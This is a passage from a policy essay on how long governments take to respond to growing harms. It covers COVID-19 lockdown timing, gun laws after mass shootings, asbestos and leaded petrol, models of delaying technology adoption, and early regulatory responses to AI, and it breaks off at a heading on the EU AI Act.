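Governments responded to COVID-19 faster than to the other slow-building threats, and at almost the same time. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied five measures in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement and running public information campaigns. Within two weeks in March 2020, four of the five had spread to about 80 per cent of the countries.

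*Back to basics*, a study of restrictions in Europe, found that governments closed schools at about the same time even though case numbers were growing at different rates in their countries. Two weeks before the closures, France was the only country in the study with any recorded deaths. Most of these governments were therefore reacting to harm they saw abroad or expected at home.

Sebhatu and colleagues tested whether governments were copying one another. Their statistical model estimates the rate at which countries adopt a measure on any given day after their first case, provided they have not adopted it already. Each characteristic of a country multiplies that rate by some factor. For every other country in the same region that had already adopted the measure, the factor was 1.32. Five earlier adopters would therefore raise the rate about fourfold, since

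1.32⁵ ≈ 4.0.

A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of how quickly it adopted measures. Stronger democracies acted more slowly, though this result only just met the usual standard of statistical significance. On a democracy index from 0 to 100, each extra point multiplied the adoption rate by 0.939, so a country ten points higher adopted measures at roughly half the rate. Stronger democracies were also more sensitive to what nearby countries did.

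Imitation makes sense when nobody knows what works. A government that acts when its neighbours do is less likely to stand out for waiting too long. In an article for IREF, Luigi Curini notes that the media constantly compared countries' responses, which made copying politically safe. But *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* (2021) found that expectations of severe economic costs delayed action, as did expectations about how much the health system could handle.

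The evidence for imitation has a weakness. The model counts days from each country's first case, so the number of earlier adopters partly reflects the calendar date. All these governments saw the same alarming news in the same weeks, including a widely read forecast from Imperial College London on 16 March. The virus also spread between neighbours, so nearby countries had similar reasons to act. Sebhatu and colleagues partly addressed this. Their results stayed the same when they accounted for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, and adoptions in the same region had a stronger effect than adoptions across the OECD as a whole.

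Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025) offer firmer evidence in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, which followed OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. They found that governments tended to tighten restrictions after their neighbours did, but not to relax them after their neighbours did. If countries were only responding to a shared epidemic, we'd expect them to move together in both directions. The difference is easier to explain if governments feared blame for doing too little more than blame for doing too much. Curini and colleagues suggest that some restrictions may have stayed in place too long as a result.

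A government that hasn't spent years preparing a measure can copy a neighbour's instead. It doesn't have to design the measure itself, and it can see whether people elsewhere accept it. But the measure may not suit its own situation. Sebhatu and colleagues warn that some countries may have locked down too early or too late because they followed others.

The spring of 2020 is also the clearest evidence against a fixed minimum time of years, or even months, for institutional change. Many countries closed schools nationwide within days of deciding to, which changed the daily routine of millions of families. A defender of the fixed minimum can fairly reply that these were temporary orders to stop doing familiar things, and that people need longer to learn something new or build a lasting institution. The minimum time would then depend on what people have to learn and do, and would not be the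 same for all institutions.

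## How often does visible harm lead to new law?

Visible harm often leads to proposals for new laws, but much less reliably to new laws. Researchers who count every event, including those that led to no change, find a weaker link between disasters and reform than the famous cases suggest. Countries that suffer unusually bad floods, storms or earthquakes report no more progress in disaster policy than other countries. American states consider more gun bills after a mass shooting, but the clearest change in the laws they pass is that Republican-controlled legislatures loosen more gun restrictions.

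### Disasters in 85 countries

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether natural disasters lead governments to prepare better for the next one. Under a 2005 United Nations plan, the Hyogo Framework for Action, governments scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers compared 85 countries' average scores in 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and checked whether countries that had suffered more from disasters in the earlier period improved more.

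The researchers judged each country's disasters against its own past, because a flood that would shock one country is routine in another. Suppose natural hazards killed an average of 100 people a year in a country between 1980 and 2011, but 250 a year between 2007 and 2011. Its score for deaths would be 2.5. They did the same for the number of events, the number of people affected and the economic losses.

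Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress and 17 reported getting worse. The correlation between disasters and progress was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan, for example, both suffered economic losses far above their usual level. Chile later reported the second-largest improvement of any country, 0.85 points. Japan reported none, although its disasters included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Emergency preparedness was a partial exception. It tended to improve more after costly disasters, though this depended on which years the researchers used as a baseline.

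The findings are good evidence that a bad run of disasters doesn't reliably lead a government to overhaul its policy. They are much weaker evidence about single laws or quick responses. A law that raised the score for one of the 22 activities by a full point would add only about 0.05 to a country's average. If a government reformed within months of a disaster in 2008, its starting score would already include part of the improvement, so the change would look smaller than it was. Governments also reported their own scores, though they had little to gain by exaggerating because no money depended on the results.

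### More gun bills, looser gun laws

Mass shootings are a better test of quick responses, because each has an exact date and all fifty American states keep records of their bills. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected data on 169 mass shootings and on 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from 1990 to 2014. They included a shooting if it killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the attacker, and had no connection with gangs or other crime. To control for national trends, they compared changes in a state's legislation after a shooting with changes in other states over the same period.

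In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The increase was larger after shootings that killed more people or got more television coverage. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths in this period. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

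Only about one gun bill in six became law over the whole period. At that rate, 2.4 extra bills per shooting would produce about two extra laws for every five shootings. Luca and colleagues found 9 per cent more gun laws in the year after a shooting, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance.

Eight people, hired without being told the purpose of the study, classified each law as tightening or loosening gun control. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun control more than doubled in the year after a mass shooting. That number did not change significantly in states with Democratic legislatures, and the number of laws that tightened gun control did not change significantly under either party. After a gunman attacked Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, for instance, Florida passed a law that let teachers carry guns in schools. One supporter argued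 that armed staff could stop the next attacker.

The evidence on tightening is weaker than the evidence on bills. The classifiers disagreed about nearly half the laws, so this part of the analysis covers only 37 per cent of them and could have missed a moderate increase in tightening. States did pass more tightening laws under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result depends on only 11 cases. The method also can't detect a nationwide reaction, because such a reaction would change the comparison states too.

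The politics may have changed since 2014. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that campaigners for gun control had become better organised and would be ready to promote specific policies whenever guns were in the news. Their opponents had organised too, and more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

### Do legislators change their votes?

Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, scored 14,585 state legislators on their gun votes between 2011 and 2022, using ratings of more than 15,000 bills by the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence. They then compared the scores of 90 legislators before and after one of 53 mass shootings in their districts with the scores of legislators whose districts never had one.

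On average, the 90 legislators' positions hardly changed. The estimated shift was 0.024 on a scale where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely legislators differ, is 0.73. The margin of error rules out a shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Chen and Kappelman also found no clear shift when they looked separately at each party, at school shootings, or at the deadliest attacks. Voters in these districts did not replace their legislators with people who voted differently on guns.

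One of the best-known examples of a legislator changing his mind also looks doubtful. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. John McKinney, the Republican leader in the state senate, represented the town and later helped pass a strict gun law. His score moved a long way towards gun control. But shifts that large were just as common among legislators with no shooting in their districts, and nearly all of his change appears in his score for 2012, although the shooting did not happen until the middle of December.

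In interviews, five Californian legislators who had mass shootings in their districts said they wanted to act and felt strong pressure from their parties. One Republican recalled being warned that every tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars at the next election, though Chen and Kappelman couldn't confirm the story. Public opinion was not the obstacle to the most popular measures. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 92 per cent of American adults favoured background checks for all gun sales, about the same level of support as Australia's prime minister had for his gun laws in 1996.

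Taken together, the two American studies suggest that mass shootings change which bills legislators propose but not how they vote, so the party in control decides whether the law becomes stricter or looser. However, Chen and Kappelman measured only votes, and their comparison would miss the effect of a shooting that moved legislators equally across the country.

### Four kinds of observable harm

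These legislators knew about the shootings, so more information would probably not have changed their votes. The visibility reply is about observable harms, but "observable" can mean that experts can measure the harm, that the public notices it, that someone can trace it to a cause, or that the people who must act accept that it calls for a new rule. Decades can pass between one of these and the next.

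A mass shooting is easy to notice and count, but it leads to opposite proposals because politicians disagree about the cause. Those who blame easy access to guns want to restrict them, while those who blame the lack of an armed defender want more people to carry guns.

Asbestos and leaded petrol did harm for decades before governments controlled them effectively. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes histories of both. The agency selected its cases for their lessons, so they can't show how often governments ignore warnings. Five of the stories in the second volume illustrate the benefits of responding quickly, according to the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb. Long histories can still show what was missing at each stage.

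### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a fire-resistant, fibrous mineral that manufacturers used in insulation, brakes and more than a hundred other products. Its dust causes asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the warnings and the official response in Britain.

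| Year | Warning | British response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | A factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reports lung injuries from the dust | None |
| 1906 | A London doctor describes a worker who said he was the last survivor of ten; a French inspector reports about 50 deaths | An inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
| 1930 | A government survey finds asbestosis in 66 per cent of workers with 20 years or more in the job | Rules on factory dust, 1931 |
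| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the usual risk of lung cancer in long-serving workers | Compensation for lung cancer about 30 years later, and only for workers who also had asbestosis |
| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma | Stricter factory rules in 1969, which ignore cancer |
| 1979 | A government inquiry recommends tighter limits and some bans | Little until 1982 |
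| 1982 | A television documentary follows a woman with mesothelioma | The government carries out the 1979 recommendations, then adds licensing and lower limits in 1984 |
| 1986 | The World Health Organization's cancer agency concludes that all three types of asbestos cause cancer | New rules in 1987 and a complete ban in 1998, in force in 1999 |

Before 1930, the main thing missing was measurement of the harm. Deane wrote that only reliable death statistics would be convincing proof, and that she had neither the time nor the means to collect them. Nobody checked the story of the nine dead workers. Official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, though, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, based on evidence that British officials considered too weak.

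Once the government did count cases, it made rules within a year, as the visibility reply predicts. Officials now accepted that asbestos dust was harmful, but they did not accept that they had to do much about it. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who worked with the finished material, such as insulation workers, who were often in more danger. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

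It was hard to link the cancers to current working conditions. Lung cancer appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed asbestos dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. By then the factories were less dusty, so a company could blame the deaths on past conditions, and nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 years. Smoking was also causing more and more lung cancer, which made the link even harder to prove. Visitors to asbestos plants met healthy retired workers but not the workers who had died, so the work seemed safe.

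The companies made these difficulties worse. In 1953, the asbestos firm Turner Brothers asked Doll, an independent researcher, to study its workers, and its directors then tried to suppress his findings. In the United States, a manufacturer refused to show its records to the doctor Irving Selikoff, who had seen asbestos diseases in 15 of 17 patients from one plant. He used trade union records instead and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 long-serving insulation workers.

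The 1982 documentary told the story of Alice Jefferson, who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months and was dying at 47. It contained little that experts didn't already know, and Doll himself was among those who criticised it as unscientific and emotional. Yet the government responded with measures that its own inquiry had recommended three years earlier. Public attention prompted action here that expert measurement had not, though officials could act quickly partly because they already had a plan.

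### Who measured the lead?

In the early 1920s General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how a chemist warned American health officials in 1922 that lead dust from exhausts would hang over busy streets. When the head of the Public Health Service asked about the danger, General Motors replied that it had considered the question very seriously, but admitted it had no experimental data.

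The public soon noticed part of the harm. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of each other, after hallucinations and other signs of poisoning, and 35 more fell severely ill. Newspapers covered the deaths prominently, and New York State banned leaded petrol. The companies answered that deaths in a factory did not show what the risk was in the street. They could cite animal experiments by the government's Bureau of Mines, which had found no danger to the public. But General Motors had paid for the work, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, had the right to approve drafts and kept the word "lead" out of them.

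Health officials, scientists and the companies met in Washington in May 1925 for less than seven hours. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm, and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government never did, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the research on tetraethyl lead.

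As a result, the industry controlled the measurements. Its leading expert, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the compound with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. When critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing lead, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found it in them too.

The geochemist Clair Patterson found the flaw in 1965. From measurements of lead in ancient ice and old human remains, he concluded that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than people did before industrialization. Kehoe's farmers were contaminated too, so a comparison with them couldn't show that anyone was safe. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked for his dismissal.

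The United States began to restrict lead in petrol before scientists had their clearest evidence of how it harmed children. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes but are ruined by lead. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in petrol's lead content. Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont sued, and a court set the rule aside, but an appeal court restored it in 1976, holding that under the relevant law the agency should act before harm occurred. Needleman's study, which linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence scores, did not appear until 1979.

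Some of the best evidence on the cause came from the rule's effects. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half, and the level in the average American's blood fell by 37 per cent. Sales of leaded petrol for cars ended in 1995, seventy years after the Washington meeting.

Governments in Europe acted at different speeds on much the same evidence. Germany cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and to 0.15 in 1976. Britain decided on a reduction in 1971 but postponed it, and chose the 0.15 limit only in 1981. Britain had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, which may explain some of the difference.

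British policy then changed abruptly. A well-funded campaign, CLEAR, publicised the science and lobbied politicians. In April 1983, with an election approaching, a royal commission recommended that all new cars run on unleaded petrol, and the government accepted within half an hour. This required a European law, which passed in 1985, partly because Germany by then wanted catalytic converters to protect its forests.

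Needleman and Gee were both involved in the events their histories describe. The lead industry attacked Needleman personally over his research, and Gee had advised a trade union on asbestos. A historian with no connection to either side might judge the companies' motives less harshly. But the main dates and rules are on the public record, and the gap between warning and rule would be long under any interpretation.

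### When does visibility shorten the lag?

Better measurement shortens the lag most when officials would act if they knew how bad the harm was. For asbestos, 71 years passed between Deane's report and the stricter rules of 1969. The government took 32 years to count cases of asbestosis and one year to make the first rules, then barely enforced them for 38 years. An earlier survey could have avoided much of the initial 32-year delay, but would have done little about the weak enforcement that followed.

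The measurements also have to come from someone the industry doesn't control. Kehoe collected extensive data on lead, but the data delayed action because he chose the wrong comparison group. A duty on firms to report harm would have the same weakness unless outsiders could check the figures.

A harm also gets a quicker response if it follows soon after its cause. Doctors linked the poisonous medicine of 1937 to its victims within weeks, whereas a worker who breathed asbestos in 1950 might fall ill in 1990, after the factory had closed. If governments wait until a slow harm is plain, many people will already have had the exposure that will kill them. To act sooner, governments have to rely on indirect evidence, such as animal experiments or levels of a poison in the blood, which opponents can dispute much more easily than a death.

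A harm that everyone can see and trace may still not lead to a law if the people who can block one disagree about the remedy. Public attention can make it politically risky to block a law, as it did in Australia, but an American legislator may risk more by breaking with the party on guns. Opposition can also end when business interests change. General Motors had helped create Ethyl but sold it in 1962, and by 1970 the carmaker needed petrol without lead. General Motors' change of position probably did more to bring about the American rule on leaded petrol than any new discovery about children's health.

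Waiting for proof can also make the later steps harder, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. The legal scholar Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, puts much of the blame on the evidence that American agencies need to justify a rule. By the time they have it, a new industry may have gained enough lobbyists and customers to resist them. Leaded petrol fits this pattern well. The companies halted sales for a time in 1925, little more than two years after the fuel went on sale, but by 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Wansley admits that he can't prove the pattern in general, and bases it mainly on electronic cigarettes and on fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. If he is right, harm can become visible too late to do much to speed up regulation.

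## How much harm builds up while governments wait?

How much harm builds up while a government waits depends on how fast the harm grows as well as on how long the response takes. If the response takes two years, a harm that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in that time, while one that doubles every two years grows only twofold. Waiting is sometimes worth the added harm, because people learn something during the delay that leads to a better rule.

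### Doublings during the delay

Suppose a harm doubles every d months and the government needs L months to respond. The delay has room for L/d doublings, so the harm grows by a factor of

2^(L/d).

| Doubling time of the harm | Growth during a 24-month response | Growth during a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 4 times |
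| 4 months | 64 times | 8 times |

Responding a year sooner makes little difference when harm grows slowly, but a large difference when it grows quickly. If harm doubles at regular intervals, the end of the delay matters most, because the last doubling period adds about as much harm as all the time before it.

A government can also start responding sooner. If better monitoring reveals a harm at a tenth of the size, officials notice it 3.3 doublings earlier, since 2^3.3 is about 10. That is 20 months earlier if the harm doubles every six months, and 13 months earlier if it doubles every four. In both cases, the final harm is a tenth of what it would have been. In every row of the table, making monitoring ten times as sensitive prevents more harm than cutting a year off the response.

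Detecting harm early helps only if officials respond to small harm as promptly as they would have responded to large harm. The history of asbestos suggests they often won't, and a government that acts only after a public outcry gains little from detecting harm earlier. More sensitive monitoring will probably also produce more false alarms.

### When harm doesn't keep doubling

Many harms don't grow exponentially. If a factory process injures the same number of workers every month, a two-year delay causes twice as many injuries as a one-year delay, and the formula badly overestimates the harm from waiting.

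A harm that doubles at first has to spread more slowly as fewer unaffected people remain. Suppose a new kind of fraud has hit 1 per cent of households and is doubling every six months. The doubling formula gives 16 per cent after two years and an impossible 256 per cent after four. An S-shaped curve with the same early growth gives 14 per cent after two years and 72 per cent after four. The doubling formula is therefore a good guide only while most potential victims are still unharmed.

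When harm would come all at once, in a single catastrophe, a longer delay raises the chance that it happens before the rule takes effect. If the chance is 1 per cent a month, it adds up to 11 per cent over one year and 21 per cent over two, roughly in proportion to the delay. If the monthly chance starts at 1 per cent but doubles every six months, the total over two years is about 70 per cent.

### A week earlier in March 2020

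The early weeks of an epidemic are a good test of the formula, because each infected person infects several others. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21 per cent a day until 20–23 March 2020, doubling every 3.6 days. By the formula, a week's delay multiplies cases by 3.8 and two weeks' delay by 14, so acting one week earlier should have prevented 74 per cent of the cases, and acting two weeks earlier 93 per cent.

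Their simulations gave the same two percentages. They moved both the voluntary distancing of 17 March and the lockdown of 24 March to earlier dates and left the growth rate in each phase unchanged. The simulations assume exponential growth too, so the match is less impressive than it looks. They also assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when far fewer had died.

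By this estimate, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June, and acting two weeks earlier about 43,000. The final week of delay therefore led to nearly four times as many deaths as the week before it. Starting earlier could also have shortened the lockdown needed to reach the same low number of new cases from 69 days to 35.

Models with other assumptions give smaller effects. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, and that doing so a week later would have raised them to 132,800. For Italy, *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates a 44 per cent reduction from acting a week earlier.

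Arnold and colleagues also cite an American estimate by Pei and colleagues, who used county records of cases and deaths to work out how transmission fell after mid-March, then simulated the same fall starting earlier. Acting one week earlier would have prevented 54 per cent of the deaths reported by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 per cent. If the epidemic had grown at a constant rate, one week would have reduced deaths by a factor of 2.2 and two weeks by a factor of 4.7, or 79 per cent. Growth probably varied between places and weeks. Johns Hopkins' review of the study, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, objects that it lumps all the control measures together and applies mainly to densely populated areas.

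*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the exact date of an order changed the time to the epidemic's peak by only about a day, although regions that acted especially late took much longer to reach it. This is weak evidence that delay does little harm, because the time to the peak doesn't measure how many people died before it. A more serious reason to doubt the harm of delay is that an earlier lockdown might have led to a larger second wave. Some of the deaths would then only have come later, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

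The COVID-19 studies also help show that L has to run until the harm stops growing, which may be well after the government signs the rule. A measure takes time to work after it starts. In the simulations in *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures*, critical infections peaked about 15 days after a perfect intervention and about 30 days after one that was 70 per cent effective.

### Opposition grows along with use

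Delay also makes a rule harder to adopt. Suppose a ban would cost each user of a product £50, and the number of users doubles every year from 100,000. The ban would cost users £5 million now and £40 million in three years. If the harm grows just as fast, the ban will be as worthwhile as before, but the manufacturers will have more money and more customers to help them fight it.

Wansley describes a short period in which many kinds of regulation are politically possible. Before fracking became important to the economy and e-cigarettes became popular, no powerful coalition opposed restrictions on them. American agencies tend to let this period pass while they gather the evidence they need to justify a rule. A firm can try to gain time by flooding the agency with comments, since a court may later review how the agency answered them. Meanwhile, the public gets used to the product, which makes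 regulation harder even without lobbying.

Wansley warns that one widely reported crash could turn the public against self-driving cars and end the chance of a safe transition to them. A shocking event may get a rule passed quickly, but it can also make a moderate rule politically impossible.

If opposition grows with use, delay can cause more delay. Suppose a rule would normally take 24 months, but each doubling of the industry adds two months of lobbying and litigation. If both the industry and the harm double every six months, the rule takes 36 months, because six doublings add 12 months to the original 24. The harm then grows 64-fold instead of 16-fold. If each doubling added six months, the rule would never arrive. Nobody has measured how much delay an industry's growth adds, and the pressure for a rule may grow too, so these figures only illustrate how waiting could end the chance to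 make a rule.

### When is it worth waiting to learn?

The case for waiting rests on option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. A company that buys an option on land can build there if the town grows and let the option lapse if it doesn't. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute applies the idea to AI laws. He argues that regulators who wait can still act once they know where the problems are, whereas a premature law may impose costs and miss the real harm. In the meantime, he would rely on existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law.

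The argument depends on whether regulation or the technology is delayed. A government that waits while the technology spreads can still choose a different rule later, but it may lose the option of a world without the technology. Delaying the technology keeps both options open, but society gives up the benefits in the meantime. Winter and Bullock therefore use option value in *Radical Optionality* to argue that governments should prepare now, so that they have more choices if AI becomes extremely powerful.

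*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model to show that it matters a great deal whether people can stop using a technology. As an invented example, suppose each period is a year and the technology has a one-in-five chance of being harmful. It produces a net gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a net loss of 45 a year if it is harmful. Using it everywhere in the first year loses 1 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1).

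If the technology is harmful and everyone uses it, people are certain to discover the harm by the end of the first year. The chance is 50% if only half the economy uses it, or if nobody uses it and it is tested in laboratories. In the second year, everyone uses the technology unless harm has been discovered. If it has, people stop using it or, if they can't stop, keep using it at the first year's level. The average gains over the two years are as follows.

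| First-year policy | If people can stop using it | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it | 7 | −2 |
| Half the economy uses it | 3 | 0.75 |
| Nobody uses it and laboratories test it | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When people can stop, the best policy is to let everyone use the technology. The first year brings an average loss of 1, but people learn for certain whether to continue. When they can't stop, the best policy is to wait for the laboratory results. Better laboratory tests would strengthen the case for waiting in both columns. Gans thinks such tests work well for products like medicines, but may miss harms that arise only when many people change their behaviour, as they might with a new social media algorithm.

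These results assume that the government acts as soon as it learns of the harm. If it needed the whole second year to pass a ban, letting everyone use the technology would be worth −2 even if people could easily stop. A slow enough government therefore has to treat a reversible technology as irreversible. This is a strong reason for governments to respond faster, and it weakens the case for learning from widespread use where they can't yet do so.

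Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that people learn about the risk as time passes, however few of them use the technology. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one might cause a disaster, and an industry using it when that happens might be unable to switch back. In their main example, people start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If no disaster has happened, their estimate falls to about 13 per cent after ten years and about 8 per cent after twenty.

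An industry should switch to a new technology when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. In the first year, the chance of a disaster that leaves a given industry stuck is only 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%, but the damage would continue indefinitely at one to five times the industry's output. The best plan spreads adoption over about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and over almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

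In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for damage grows along with its usefulness, while most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay sacrifices little. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The 40- and 60-year figures are best read as evidence that irreversible damage can justify long delays, rather than as a timetable.

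Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the industries where it could do most harm until the risk has fallen. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people learn both from use and from the passage of time, and that nobody can reverse an expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour limiting how far a firm may expand in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's. Their model, like Gans's, requires a regulator who can act promptly on new evidence.

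Wansley proposes that agencies run controlled experiments with a new technology and temporarily restrict it everywhere else. They could then learn from real use without letting an industry become entrenched. He accepts that this won't work for harms that take decades to appear, and that experiments with catastrophic risks may be impossible or unethical.

Policy also partly determines how easily a choice of technology can be reversed. Gans notes that early choices in nuclear power followed military needs and then became hard to change, even though other designs might have been safer. He suggests funding research on less popular AI designs, so that regulators have an alternative if the main one proves harmful.

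### How far AI could advance in two years

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026.

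METR (2026) reports that its original data showed this time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Progress has since become faster. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a likely range of 104 to 158. During a 24-month response, the time horizon would therefore grow by a factor of

2^(730/129) ≈ 50.

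The factor ranges from about 25 to 130, though at the older pace it would be only 11. Over the 20 months that the EU takes on average to pass a law, the factor would be about 26.

The trend might not continue for two years. METR has found no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so early data can't show where growth will level off. METR is also running out of hard tasks for its tests. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and as of October 2026 it had not published time horizons for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, so the recent speed-up is probably not limited to METR's tasks.

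A 50-fold increase in the time horizon could mean much more or much less than 50 times as much harm. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the measure doesn't account for how many people use a model, what they use it for or how well others defend themselves. In two years, harm would increase about sevenfold if it grew with the square root of the time horizon, and about 2,500-fold if it grew with the square. It might also stay close to zero until models could do some particular dangerous thing, and then jump.

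Nobody knows which of these is closest, because the harm is poorly measured. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remain limited. Without repeated counts of the same harm, nobody can calculate its doubling time, so a government can't tell whether a two-year delay will double it or multiply it by 64.

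## How fast have governments and other institutions responded to AI?

Governments have often responded to AI within weeks or months of a visible change. Most of the fast responses came from officials using powers they already had, or from companies acting voluntarily. Rules that bind the companies building AI have usually taken longer, from less than nine months in China to 32 months in the European Union. By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

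| Visible change | First official act | Binding rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 (Italy) | Order against OpenAI, 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law, in force since 2018 | Service offline until 28 April 2023 |
| ChatGPT (China) | Draft rules, 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | First approved chatbots open to everyone, 31 August 2023 |
| ChatGPT (EU) | European Parliament's position on general-purpose models, June 2023 | AI Act duties, 2 August 2025 | Commission's powers begin, 2 August 2026 |
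| Sexual deepfakes, late 2017 (US) | Virginia criminal law, July 2019 | Federal law, 19 May 2025 | Platforms must remove images, from 19 May 2026 |
| Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, October 2024 (US) | Texas investigation, December 2024 | California law, 1 January 2026 | States sue OpenAI, June and October 2026 |
| Mythos's hacking ability, April 2026 (US) | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | None for developers | None |
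| Prospect of autonomous weapons, about 2012 (UN) | Talks approved, November 2013 | None | None |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. Sexual deepfakes, for example, appeared online in late 2017, but most people probably heard of them much later.

### Three responses to ChatGPT

Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ten days after a fault exposed some users' payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access four weeks later, after explaining more fully how it used data, giving people a way to object, and asking users to confirm their age.

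The authority could act this quickly because European data protection law already let it stop unlawful processing, so no new law was needed. But it could only ask for changes that protected personal data, not for changes to what the model could do or how OpenAI tested it.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for public chatbots and image generators less than two weeks after the Italian order, and the final rules took effect that August. The draft had required AI output to be true and accurate. The final version asked companies only to take steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems they did not offer to the public. The regulator could move quickly partly because it had already written rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and audio, and because it needed few other people's consent. Chinese companies were still testing their chatbots with limited groups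 of users, so the rules were in place before most of the Chinese public could use the chatbots.

### The AI Act from 2021 to 2026

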